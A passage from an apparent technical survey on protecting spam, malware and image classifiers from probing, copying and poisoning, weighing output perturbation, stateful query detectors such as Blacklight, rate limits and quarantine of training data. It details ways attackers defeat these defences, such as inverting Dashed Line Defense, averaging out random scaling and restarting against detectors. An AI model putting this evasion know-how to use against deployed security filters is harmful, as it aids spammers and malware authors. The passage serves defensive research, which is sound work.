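To restore the deployed model with hidden features, the defender must put some of them into it, where the attacker can probe them. Keeping the old split avoids this, but the synthetic results show that the model then recovers less. If each new split exposed a random half of the features, an attacker who remembered earlier rounds could have probed all but 1 in 32 of them after five deployments. In the phishing data, that would leave one or two of the 46 features still hidden.

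Sethi and Kantardzic recognise that an attacker could combine information from several rounds, and they advise defenders to keep the existing split while retraining on it gives acceptable accuracy. But they did not test such an attacker; the one in their five-attack streams used nothing learned from earlier models. New splits gave better accuracy in those streams, but that result doesn't account for the main drawback of new splits, which is that an attacker could combine what it learns from each one.

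An attacker might also try to force the defender to expose more features by creating the false drift that *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* describes. Predict-Detect has some protection, because it retrains only after labelled samples confirm that accuracy has fallen. The defender would still have to obtain 500 labels each time false drift occurred. An attacker willing to sacrifice a real campaign could also cause a real fall in accuracy, then probe whichever hidden features the defender deployed in response.

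## Giving users less exact outputs

Hiding some features does not stop an attacker from measuring the influence of those the deployed model still uses. A defender can make this harder by giving less exact answers: a label instead of a score, a score that is rounded, delayed, noisy or deliberately false, or a verdict without an explanation. Legitimate users receive the same answers, so each measure also makes the classifier less useful to them.

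### Scores in email headers

At least one commercial email filter, Proofpoint's, has exposed its scores by recording them in the headers of the messages it processed. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, an attacker who collected those scores could build a copy of the classifier and learn from it how to write malicious emails that score well. Such an attacker may hardly need to send probes, because ordinary mail arrives with its scores attached.

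Proofpoint explained in its *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) that customers commonly use the MLX engine together with a second scoring service. A copy of MLX alone might therefore be wrong about which emails the whole filter accepts. The catalogue entry describes copying and evasion, not poisoning.

Administrators may need scores to set their own thresholds, but the people sending and reading the mail rarely do. Keeping the scores in an internal log instead of the headers would cause little inconvenience.

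### The defender's problem

Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's true score for a sample $x$, and $d(x)$ its true decision. The system replies with an answer $A(x)$, which contains a decision $d_A(x)$ and perhaps a score $s_A(x)$, either of which may differ from the true one. Let $w$ stand for the influences of all the features. The defender wants an answering rule that solves

$$\min_A\ \max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} I\big(w;\,A(x_1),\dots,A(x_n)\big)$$

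subject to

$$\Pr\big[d_A(X)\neq d(X)\big]\le\alpha, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big|s_A(X)-s(X)\big|\le\delta.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the answers reveal about $w$. The maximum is over the $n$ probes because the attacker chooses them. $X$ is a sample of legitimate traffic, so $\alpha$ limits how many decisions change for honest users and $\delta$ limits the average error in their scores.

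If $\alpha$ is zero, the attacker can ignore the scores and use only the decisions, so the answers reveal at least as much as correct labels do, however the defender distorts the scores. Correct labels were enough to locate the boundary of the 20-feature filter in about 140 queries. To reveal less, the defender has to get some decisions wrong on purpose.

*MISLEADER* (2025) formulates a similar problem for model copying. It trains a replacement model to agree with the original on the defender's training data and to be hard to copy. A weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two goals, and there is no fixed limit on the harm to users. The deployed replacement is an ensemble of different models.

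Measuring harm on the training data has a drawback for a classifier that faces concept drift. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* describes defences that give false answers only to queries unlike the training data, which protects typical users. But a software vendor with a new kind of program also sends unusual queries, and would get false answers when the classifier most needs to be trained on that kind of program.

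A defender who alters decisions has to keep the unaltered ones for internal use. If the pipeline stores the altered decisions as pseudo-labels, the defender poisons their own training data.

### Labels, rounded scores and delays

Returning only labels is the simplest measure. It hides the exact scores, but attackers can still search for the decision boundary, and users can no longer tell a borderline verdict from a certain one.

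Rounding is a compromise, but it hides less than one might expect. In the earlier example, the filter's score was 0.20 for the starting sample, 0.60 with feature 7 switched on, and 0.21 with feature 8 switched on. The table shows what the attacker can conclude about the two weights from the same three queries.

| Score reported | Weight of feature 7 | Weight of feature 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 1.79 | 0.06 |
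| To two decimals | 1.74 to 1.84 | 0 to 0.12 |
| To one decimal | 1.30 to 2.35 | −0.64 to 0.64 |

Even when scores are rounded to one decimal, the attacker can tell that feature 7 has at least twice the influence of feature 8. Rounded scores also give the attacker more boundaries to search than a simple verdict does. The score changes at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so there are ten boundaries instead of one, and repeated halving can find them all. A feature too weak to change the decision may still change the rounded score. If users need more than a verdict, a few broad levels, like SpamBayes's "unsure", reveal less than a rounded score.

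Delaying the answers slows an attacker who needs one answer before choosing the next query, though it removes no information. The delay adds less time than the number of queries suggests. An attacker with exact scores can send all 21 queries as one batch and wait only once. With labels alone, they can search along all 20 features in parallel, so the seven halvings take seven rounds. With a one-day delay, those rounds would take a week, and a pipeline that retrains weekly might replace the model before the attacker finished. But few people will wait a day for a verdict on a file they want to open. Mail can perhaps wait ten minutes, in which case seven rounds take little more than an hour.

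### Random answers that reveal confidence

Sethi and colleagues tested a version of their 50-model ensemble that randomised its decisions. If 80% of the models voted "legitimate", this version accepted the sample with probability 0.8 instead of always accepting it. They intended the randomness to mislead the attacker most where the models disagreed. (The paper's worked example prints the inequality backwards.)

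Randomisation worked fairly well against an Anchor Points attacker who believed every answer, lowering the EAR by 22.9% on average over five datasets. When the attacker instead sent each probe five times and treated it as accepted only if all five answers were acceptances, the EAR rose by 16.7%, to within an average of 5.1% of the rate against an ensemble that did not randomise.

The repeated probes work because they select for confidence. If the ensemble accepts a sample with probability $v$, it accepts it five times in a row with probability $v^5$:

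| Share of models voting "legitimate" | Accepted once | Accepted five times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% |

An ordinary majority vote gives the same answer whether the share of votes to accept, $v$, is 0.80 or 0.99. An attacker who repeats a query to the randomised ensemble can tell these cases apart, because the frequency of acceptance estimates $v$. With about 100 repeats, the standard error of that estimate is at most 0.05, so a defence meant to reveal less than a label instead reveals a noisy score.

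The experiment measured only evasion. However, nearly all the models agree on most of the samples that survive five repeats, as in the high-confidence attack, so these samples would probably be harder to detect and to train against.

The randomness directly causes filtering errors for users. The filter rejects a legitimate message with 80% of the votes one time in five, though a majority vote would always accept it. A spam message with 20% of the votes would never pass a majority vote, but a spammer who sends ten copies has an 89% chance of getting at least one through the randomized filter. If the pipeline uses the random verdicts as pseudo-labels, it stores any copy that gets through as legitimate, so it should store the majority verdict instead.

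Noise unrelated to confidence does not have this leak. Suppose a filter gives the wrong answer to a random fifth of all queries, whatever the votes. An attacker who repeats a query five times and takes the majority answer recovers the true label 94% of the time, but learns nothing else. However, the filter also mishandles a fifth of its legitimate mail. Sethi and colleagues cite a consistent theoretical result from Vorobeychik and Li (2014), who found that choosing among classifiers at random is the best policy against an attacker who wants one particular sample accepted, while not randomising is best against one who will use any sample that gets through.

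### Noise fixed for each input

Attackers can average out random noise by submitting the same input many times. A defender can prevent this by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same inexact score.

An attacker can average out the noise added to a classifier's scores by sending slightly different versions of a message. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a "smoothing attack" that averages a model's predictions over several altered versions of an input. A spammer could add a different harmless word to each copy, choosing words that the filter ignores, so that the true score stays the same while the noise changes. If the noise in the log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 versions reduces the error to 0.1.

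An attacker can average out noise that varies between similar messages, but if similar messages get the same noise, the attacker can remove it by subtraction. If the filter adds 0.3 to the log-odds of both the starting sample and the sample with feature 7 switched on, the difference between their log-odds is still exactly the weight of feature 7.

Returning the same complete answer to similar queries avoids both problems. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues describe AdvQDet, a system that protects an image classifier by comparing each query with earlier ones and returning the stored prediction if it finds a close match. They point out that its developers did not report how often it wrongly matches images from different classes, which would give an honest user the prediction for somebody else's image.

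Reusing stored answers looks dangerous for a mail filter. A spammer could send a real newsletter, wait for the filter to accept it, and then send a near-copy with a fraudulent link. If the two were similar enough, the filter would reuse its answer for the newsletter and accept the fraudulent copy.

### An algorithm for altering scores

Most recent work on altered outputs keeps the labels correct and falsifies the scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) proposes a way to do this without randomness. It targets attackers who change an input step by step and keep each change that lowers the margin, the gap between the top two scores. The label changes when the margin reaches zero.

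The method replaces the true margin $L$ with a false one. It first divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and finds the start of the interval that contains $L$, which is $b=\tau\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor$. The remainder is $r=L-b$. It then cuts each interval into many narrow strips that belong alternately to an upper and a lower branch, and reports

$$L'=\begin{cases} b+h\tau+(1-h)\,r & \text{if } r \text{ falls in an upper strip,}\\ b+h\tau-h\,r & \text{if } r \text{ falls in a lower strip.}\end{cases}$$

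The researchers mainly used $\tau=6$, $h=0.3$, and strips that each cover 2% of the interval. With these settings, an attacker who has brought the margin down to 13.9 sees the following:

| True margin | Strip | Margin shown |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | Lower | 13.23 |
| 13.7 | Upper | 14.99 |
| 13.6 | Lower | 13.32 |

The last two inputs are improvements, but they look worse than the first, so the attacker rejects them and gets stuck. An attacker who reverses the rule and looks for higher margins gets stuck in the same way on the upper branch. The reported margin is never wrong by more than $\tau$, and the label never changes.

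Fu and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, with up to 2,500 queries per image. The attacker used Square Attack, a search method that changes square patches of an image, in its standard form and in three forms adapted to defences of this kind. The table gives the results for one classifier, on 1,000 images that it labelled correctly when undefended. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy under any of the four forms.

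| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under standard attack | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise added to inputs | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

AAA is an older method that makes the scores slope the wrong way. Its linear version did best of all the defences against the standard attack but worst once the attacker reversed direction, so testing against only the standard attack would have led to choosing the wrong defence. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a similar way around the sine version. Its attack switches direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised the success rate from 46% to 81% but also raised the average number of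 queries per successful attack from 115 to almost 3,000.

Dashed Line Defense has a weakness that none of the four attacks exploited. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can tell which branch a reported margin came from, which Fu and colleagues assume is not possible. Within each interval, the upper branch produces only values above $b+h\tau$ and the lower branch only values below it, so the attacker can identify the branch and reverse the calculation. For a reported margin of 14.99, the interval starts at 12 and the excess is 2.99. That is more than $h\tau=1.8$, so the true remainder is $(2.99-1.8)/0.7=1.7$ and the true margin is 13.7. The protection therefore depends on keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret, but an attacker could probably work them out against a linear filter by changing one feature in small steps and watching the slopes and jumps.

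### Random scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence multiplies the classifier's logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) by a new random positive number $m$ for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change. In a test on small images, Square Attack succeeded every time without a defence, 60% of the time when $m$ ranged from 0.5 to 10, and 43% of the time when it ranged from 0.5 to 1,000. With noise added to the inputs instead, the attack succeeded at least 79% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by up to 3.4 percentage points.

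The researchers also tested an attacker who averages ten answers at every step. Averaging raised the success rate from 40% to 55% with the narrow range and from 36% to 43% with the wide one. The researchers acknowledge that enough repeats could eliminate the randomness.

An attacker could do that more efficiently than by averaging. With a two-class linear filter that returns the scaled log-odds, they could send each query 19 times and keep the most extreme answer, which is typically within about 5% of the true log-odds times the largest possible $m$. That multiplier is the same for every query, so it does not affect the relative influence of the features. The number of queries would rise from 21 to about 400, and a wider range for $m$ would hardly change that.

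### Slightly wrong labels

*The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Kilcher and Hofmann, 2017) describes a defence meant to disrupt the training of an attacker's surrogate model, rather than the search for a single input that evades the classifier. It slightly changes the classifier's "labels", meaning the full list of class probabilities, with the change chosen to do the most damage to an attacker who trains on them.

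The classifier first computes its true probabilities $y$ for the query. It then treats its own model as a stand-in for the attacker's, since the attacker is trying to build a copy of it. For that model, it calculates the gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that training on this answer would make to the model's parameters $\theta$. Next it works out whether raising or lowering each probability would make this adjustment larger, and moves each one by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the more harmful direction:

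$$y^*=y+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\nabla_y\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\,c(F_\theta,x,y)\big\|_2\Big),$$

where $F_\theta$ is the model and $c$ is the cost that training tries to reduce. Finally, the defender can adjust the results so that they again add up to 1.

The researchers attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with ten kinds of surrogate. Each attacker started with 150 labelled images, which were enough to train most surrogates to over 60% accuracy, and then added more by querying the classifier. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.003, training on the altered answers reduced the surrogates' accuracy to little better than guessing. The classifier's top label stayed the same more than 99.9% of the time.

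Such a small change cannot hide much information. In the 20-feature filter, errors of 0.003 in the scores would shift the estimate for feature 7 by about 0.03 at most, which is less than the uncertainty from rounding to two decimals. This would barely affect an attacker who solves equations instead of training a neural network. The method probably worked by making a particular training procedure unstable, and an attacker might fix that by limiting the size of each adjustment. Kilcher and Hofmann name a simpler countermeasure, which is to keep only the top label. They correctly argue that training on labels alone is much less efficient, but because the attacker has this option, the defence can't do better than returning only labels.

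### Users who need accurate scores

A defender whose users don't need scores should return only labels, not altered scores. Users who do need scores usually need them to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are spam. An organisation that quarantines mail scoring above 0.9 and marks mail scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 as suspicious relies on this calibration.

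Random scaling with $m$ between 0.5 and 10 would turn a true score of 0.60 into anything from 0.55 to 0.98. The organisation would quarantine such a message about 48% of the time, even though, by the filter's estimate, it is barely more likely to be spam than not. Analysts who sort messages by score would also see a message with a true score of 0.73 ranked above one with 0.88 about 22% of the time. Dashed Line Defense with $\tau=6$ would report a true score of 0.60 as 0.84. A smaller $\tau$ would distort the score less, but Fu and colleagues found that it also weakened the defence.

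The published figures look milder. Dashtbani and colleagues found that the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points with the narrow range and to 4.5 with the wide one. Their classifier was over 95% accurate and probably close to certain about most images, which left little room for distortion. Scores from a filter with many borderline cases would be distorted more. Dashtbani's team advises caution where people depend on well-calibrated scores.

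A defence can alter a system's decisions instead of its scores, which does the least harm when the options are nearly equal. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) does this for systems that predict costs and then choose the best option, such as one that recommends short videos. When two options are nearly equal, the system sometimes picks a different one. The paper proves an upper bound on how much worse the choices become and a lower bound on the expected error of attackers who fit a model to the altered choices. It leaves for future work attackers who take the defence into account.

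The idea transfers poorly to security classifiers. The second-best video is almost as good as the best, but if a filter rejects a legitimate message close to the decision boundary, the recipient loses the whole message.

A defender can also give false answers only to suspected attackers. A refusal shows attackers that they have been detected, but a plausible false answer doesn't. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe an attack, OARS, that uses a detector's refusals to learn how to avoid it. They conclude from tests on images that active defences such as false answers are necessary, but that attackers who adapt during the attack will get around any fixed defence. Ali and colleagues found that randomly cropping and resizing images reduced the success of attacks on query-tracking systems by up to 26.5%. Emails and programs have no obvious equivalent of cropping.

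### Evidence on later poisoning

All these experiments measured copying or evasion. None retrained a classifier on samples that an attacker produced after receiving altered answers, so the effect on poisoning can only be inferred.

The inference depends on who labels the training data. If the pipeline uses the classifier's verdicts as pseudo-labels and the defence leaves those verdicts unchanged, an attacker can still see which samples the pipeline will store as legitimate. Less exact scores would make it harder for the attacker to find the most influential words, so each poisoned message might do less damage.

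If the labels come from elsewhere, the backdoor experiment by Severi and colleagues gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. The attacker gained about ten percentage points by querying the classifier instead of a surrogate. A defence that made the classifier's answers useless might have removed this gain, but the attack would still have stopped the classifier from detecting almost half of the marked malware.

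### Explanations and the duty to give them

Withholding explanations removes the fastest way to copy a model, since a single counterfactual explanation can be enough to reveal a linear classifier. The attacker can still submit inputs and see how the classifier labels them. The lack of explanations mainly harms people whose inputs are misclassified, such as a software vendor who needs to know why a detector blocks a harmless program.

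A possible compromise is to choose each reason from a short standard list, with entries such as "suspicious link" or "unknown sender". If the list has 16 entries, each answer reveals at most four bits beyond the verdict. But an attacker who removes the suspicious link and tries again will learn the next reason, and after several rounds will have a list of what the filter blocks. Giving the reason only on appeal, after a person has reviewed the case, would make those rounds slow and laborious.

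Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a payment might qualify, though blocking an email rarely will. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

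Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict a user's content because it is illegal or breaks their rules. They must state the facts they relied on and whether they used automated means, but the article does not require scores or feature weights. The requirement does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, so platforms do not have to tell spammers why they were blocked, but they still owe reasons to a user whose honest post the classifier mistakes for spam.

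## Detecting and limiting probing

A classifier that returns only labels still reveals its decision boundary to anyone who can query it often enough, so a defender may try to detect the querying. A single probe rarely looks suspicious, because a message with one word changed is still an ordinary message. Stateful detection therefore looks for attacks in the history of queries. The system reduces each query to a short fingerprint, compares it with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries, and flags the query if the similarity is unusual. It can then reject the query, slow the sender down, or return a false answer.

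### How Blacklight works

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector for image classifiers that relies on attackers having to send many near-copies of the same image when searching for the decision boundary. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild* (Li, 2023) gives the fullest account of the detector.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, each between 0 and 255. Blacklight first makes each value $x$ coarser by computing

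$$Q(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{(x+s)\bmod 255}{q}\right\rfloor,$$

where $q$ is 50 and $s$ is a secret random number chosen for that position in the image. If $s$ is 17, the values 120 and 125 both become 2, so a small change usually disappears. The secret number stops the attacker from working out where one step ends and the next begins.

Blacklight then slides a window 20 values long across the image, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments. It converts each segment into a hash, a string that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The top 50 hashes in numerical order become the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier query, Blacklight flags the new query.

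Changing one value in the image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so on average it replaces fewer than one of the 50 hashes, and the altered copy still matches. The defender can look up hashes in an index instead of comparing the query with every stored image. With a million stored queries, checking a small image took 4 to 8 milliseconds, while classifying it took 50.

Li tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries, and flagged more than 96% of the queries in seven of them. In the eighth, Boundary Attack, which starts from a very different image, it flagged only 64% of the queries on three datasets. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

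Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million varied photographs and 1.74% of frames taken from videos. It needed about 2 GB of storage per million queries. That would be roughly 600 GB a day at the volume Li cites for Facebook, 300 million images a day. Li expects defenders to clear the stored fingerprints every day or two.

### Attackers who adapt

These results did not hold against later attacks. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained attackers to adjust their search while it was running and to disguise their queries when necessary. Against Blacklight on small colour images, two standard attacks succeeded 0% and 15% of the time within 5,000 queries, while the adaptive versions succeeded 98% and 78% of the time. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that adding randomness to its attack reduced Blacklight's detection rate to 0% on ImageNet, a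 large collection of photographs.

The evidence conflicts on one simpler countermeasure, in which an attacker changes at least one value in every window and so changes all the hashes. Li found that such queries avoided detection, but that the changes were so large that the answers no longer helped the attacker, and no attack succeeded. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that a similar method worked against Blacklight's recommended settings, but they support this with one example image instead of a success rate.

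Three newer detectors claimed to stop OARS, the attack that learns from a detector's refusals, every time. AdvQDet compares queries using an image model trained to recognise altered copies. QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious graphs. GWAD examines how each query differs from the one before. Ali and colleagues tested all three with other attacks:

| Detector | Attack success, first run | Queries flagged, first run | Attack success after restarts, with larger changes allowed |
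|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | over 99% | 0.7% | not tested |
| QPA | 59.5% | 17% | 96% (14 restarts) |
| AdvQDet | 21% | 41% | 75.5% (21 restarts) |

The attack on AdvQDet placed the part of the image being tested inside a different picture each time, so the full queries no longer resembled each other. A spammer could try something similar by surrounding the same test phrase with different ordinary text.

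In a restart, the attacker begins again from a new random point after the defender clears the detector's memory. If the defender clears it daily, 15 runs against QPA take 15 days and 22 runs against AdvQDet take 22 days. QPA's developers had estimated that an attacker would need 333 days on average, and Li estimated 1,092 days for the fastest attack on Blacklight. Both estimates were for particular attacks, and neither is a safe lower limit. A pipeline that retrains weekly would replace its model during a 22-day attack, which might help the defender more than the detector does.

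### Using the order of the answers

Lee and colleagues' own detector adds a second test to reduce false alarms. It first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, then applies a standard statistical test for correlation over time to the classifier's scores. When an attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer, the scores for successive queries tend to be correlated. Successive pictures from a security camera may look just as similar, but Lee and colleagues expect the pictures' scores to vary without a pattern. The defender can run this test on the internal scores even if users see only labels.

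On each of two datasets, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones. Blacklight also caught every attack, but it flagged at least 96 of the 100 harmless camera sequences on each dataset. This rate is far higher than Li's 1.74%, partly because Lee and colleagues counted sequences of 50 pictures. If each picture independently had a 1.74% chance of a false alarm, 58% of such sequences would contain at least one. The rest of the difference may be due to the fixed cameras, whose background hardly changes.

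The new detector's results probably look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers set its thresholds using pictures from the same camera footage. In streams that mixed attacks with harmless ImageNet pictures, they report an average false positive rate of 6% for their detector and 42% for Blacklight, though the paper doesn't clearly define the rate. OARS failed against the first stage on all 20 images tested from each dataset, but succeeded against Blacklight on 35% or 55% of the ImageNet images, depending on the attack it was combined with.

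An attacker who doesn't need earlier answers to choose the next query could avoid the second test. The 21 queries that reveal a 20-feature linear filter from its exact scores can be sent in any order, and a random order would remove most of the correlation. The system also needed an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on one dataset and 45 on the other. That would be soon enough to interrupt a search that needs 140 labels, but it might not stop an attacker who needs only 21 scores.

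### From images to mail and malware

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. The closest test to spam filtering is a small one in which Li adapted Blacklight to film reviews. The adapted detector caught three text attacks after two queries each, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. But people write film reviews separately, whereas newsletters, receipts and password reminders reach thousands of recipients in almost identical copies. Software vendors also release new versions that differ only slightly from the old ones. A similarity detector could flag many of these legitimate messages and programs.

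AdvQDet raised false alarms on traffic signs, which resemble each other far more than most photographs do. Ali and colleagues counted how often a sign set off an alarm by matching a sign of a different class. At the looser of two thresholds, 91% of the signs for a speed limit of 30 did so. At the stricter threshold, the figure fell to 32% for those signs but was still 73% for signs with a limit of 80.

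Blacklight also needs long inputs. With a window of 20 values, a sample with only 20 features has a single segment, and any change large enough to remain after rounding produces a completely different hash. A defender would have to fingerprint the original message or file instead of its extracted features, or use another measure of similarity. Fraud detectors that judge a payment by a few numbers may not have a longer input to fingerprint.

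The similarity assumption fits some attacks on security classifiers better than others. Finding a boundary by repeated halving produces near-identical queries, but Anchor Points also explores widely, and an attacker training a surrogate model may deliberately choose dissimilar queries. Li acknowledges that Blacklight cannot stop surrogate-model attacks. PRADA, a detector designed to catch model copying, instead checks whether the distances between one account's queries look normal. In Li's tests of attacks on images, PRADA raised an alarm only after more than 110 queries.

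A filter with only two verdicts also has fewer ways to respond. If it blocks a flagged message, the sender sees what looks like an ordinary "spam" verdict, which reveals less than an explicit error. Blacklight still failed against adaptive attackers in tests by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, even though those attackers received no separate rejection signal either. Their own adaptive defence misled attackers by returning the second most likely class, and held attack success to between 1% and 36% even in the runs most favourable to the attacker. With two classes, the second most likely class is always the opposite verdict, so a filter could mislead a spammer about a blocked message only by delivering it.

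### Rate limits and multiple accounts

A rate limit caps the number of queries each account can send, whether or not they look suspicious. If learning a model takes $Q$ queries and an attacker has $a$ accounts that can each send $r$ queries a day, the attack takes $Q/(ar)$ days. For a model that takes 10,000 queries and a limit of 100 a day, the attacker needs 100 days with one account or one day with 100 accounts. The table applies this limit to the example and to the average query counts that Tramèr and colleagues measured.

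| Model being copied | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact scores | 41 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Logistic regression, labels only | 827 | 9 days | 1 day |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 55 days | 1 day |
| Example above | 10,000 | 100 days | 1 day |
| Spam decision tree | 42,324 | 424 days | 5 days |

Rate limits work best when combined with less precise outputs. An attacker would need 15 accounts to finish 10,000 queries before a weekly retraining.

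How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to get an account. Spammers could use perhaps 1.1 million compromised accounts at the mail provider that Ramachandran and colleagues studied, so needing 15 accounts is unlikely to be an obstacle there. It may be one at a service that sells access only to verified companies. Charging for queries has a similar weakness. Sethi and Kantardzic paid about 50 cents per 1,000 probes in their cloud test, and at that price 10,000 queries cost $5. Charging one cent per query would raise that to $100, but an honest customer who checks 100 files a day would then pay $365 a year.

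Detectors that examine each account separately are also easy to evade. In Li's example, an attacker opened a new account each time Stateful Detection, an older system, raised an alarm. The attack took 328 queries, and the system stopped only six of them. Blacklight therefore compares queries from all accounts together. Li also recommends rejecting individual queries instead of banning accounts, so that a false alarm denies an honest user one answer rather than all access. Slowing down only the flagged queries would affect honest users even less.

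Internet addresses identify people no better than accounts do. An attacker can use many addresses, while an office, university or mobile network may put hundreds of people behind one. If 500 employees shared an address limited to 100 queries a day, they would reach the limit once 100 of them had sent one query each.

### Long memories and private messages

An attacker can also spread queries out until the detector has deleted the earlier ones. Keeping records for longer is feasible, since 30 days of Blacklight fingerprints would take about 60 GB at a million queries a day. AdvQDet needs roughly 95 GB for 100 million queries, or about half as much per query. But storing more queries makes it more likely that a new query will match an old one by chance.

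Keeping fingerprints for longer also increases the privacy risk, particularly for email. Hashes reveal less than stored messages, but anyone with the database and the secret numbers could test whether a particular document had passed through the filter. They could also guess short or predictable passages. The summaries that AdvQDet stores are meant to preserve what an image looks like, so they may reveal more. Replacing the secret numbers and deleting old fingerprints on a schedule would limit the harm from a leak, but patient attackers could then resume probing without being linked to their earlier queries.

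### Excluding flagged queries from automatic labelling

A query that the detector rejects may still be in the log from which the pipeline collects its training data. If the pipeline gives it a pseudo-label, the query can still poison the model even though the attacker received no answer. The pipeline should therefore never label flagged queries automatically.

When Blacklight flags a query for resembling an earlier one, the earlier query also needs to be removed from the retraining data. Blacklight cannot flag the first of two similar queries until the second arrives, and by then the first may already have a label. The pipeline can hold each sample back from training for as long as the detector keeps a record of it, and remove both samples when two match.

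The earlier spam filter example shows how excluding an attacker's messages from retraining could help. One hundred messages wrongly labelled legitimate lowered a word's log ratio from 2.48 to 1.48. If the pipeline had excluded 95 of them, the ratio would have fallen only to 2.39. If it had excluded 64, about the same percentage as the Boundary Attack queries that Blacklight caught, it would have fallen to 1.98.

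Discarding every flagged sample would also remove legitimate messages from the training data. At a false positive rate of 1.74%, a filter that handles a million messages a day would lose 17,400 legitimate ones, probably including many newsletters and receipts. Attackers could increase the loss by sending near-copies of somebody else's newsletter to get it flagged. It would be safer to keep flagged samples without their automatic labels and have people label a random selection of them, since correctly labelled attacks can improve the next model.

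The benefit of this exclusion rule is an inference. Li, Lee and colleagues, Ali and colleagues, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues all tested detectors on classifiers that did not retrain during the attack, and none measured whether excluding flagged queries protected a later model. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe freezing a model after validation as best practice, whereas a retraining pipeline keeps updating its model.

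The rule also covers only samples that resemble earlier queries. An attacker who has learned which word matters can put it into 100 messages that otherwise have little in common, and a similarity detector would not flag them. Stopping those messages requires checking the collected samples themselves.

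## Checking new training data and cleaning up after poisoning

The simplest check on a new sample needs only a record of where it came from. If the pipeline stores each sample's source, arrival time and label origin, the defender can limit how much of the training data comes from any one source. After an attack, the defender can use the same records to find what else the attacker sent.

Suppose a filter takes at most 0.1% of its training data from any one account. An attacker who wants to supply 3% of the data then needs 30 accounts. The case for such caps rests mainly on this kind of arithmetic. Like rate limits, caps help more when accounts are harder to get. They are less useful for malware from open sharing platforms, because a cap on the platform would also shut out honest uploads.

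### Quarantine and independent labels

The pipeline can also hold new samples for a while before training on them. Waiting gives antivirus companies time to correct their verdicts, users time to report spam, and a query detector time to match a sample with later probes. It also leaves the model further behind current traffic. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a classifier on one year of data, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of use. If the decline were even, each week of waiting would lower the score by about 0.01, which many defenders could accept.

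During the quarantine, the pipeline can get a second label from a source the attacker does not control. Expert analysts are the best source, though *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, calls their labelling slow and costly.

Public scanning services are a cheaper source of labels, but they are less independent than they look. According to research that *Trident* cites, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. Attackers can also provoke false detections, as somebody did to Microsoft's automation. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) built a tool that triggers false detections of harmless Android apps, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels could learn to block legitimate software. Using more engines helps only if they don't all react to the same pattern.

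Analysts can't label everything, but they can check a random sample of the quarantined data. If 2.85% of the labels are wrong, checking 100 items finds at least one error 94% of the time. If only 0.5% are wrong, analysts need to check about 600 items for a 95% chance of finding an error. An error rate of 0.5% was enough to ruin one of Košťál and Jureček's malware classifiers. One error does not prove an attack, since ordinary labelling produces mistakes too, but several from the same source would be a good reason to hold back the rest of that source's data.

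### A poisoned malware feed

Another check runs each sample through several models and accepts it only if their results agree. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested such a filter against the attack it was meant to stop. They call the attack gray-box because the attacker uses nearly the same features as the defender but doesn't have the defender's model or private training data.

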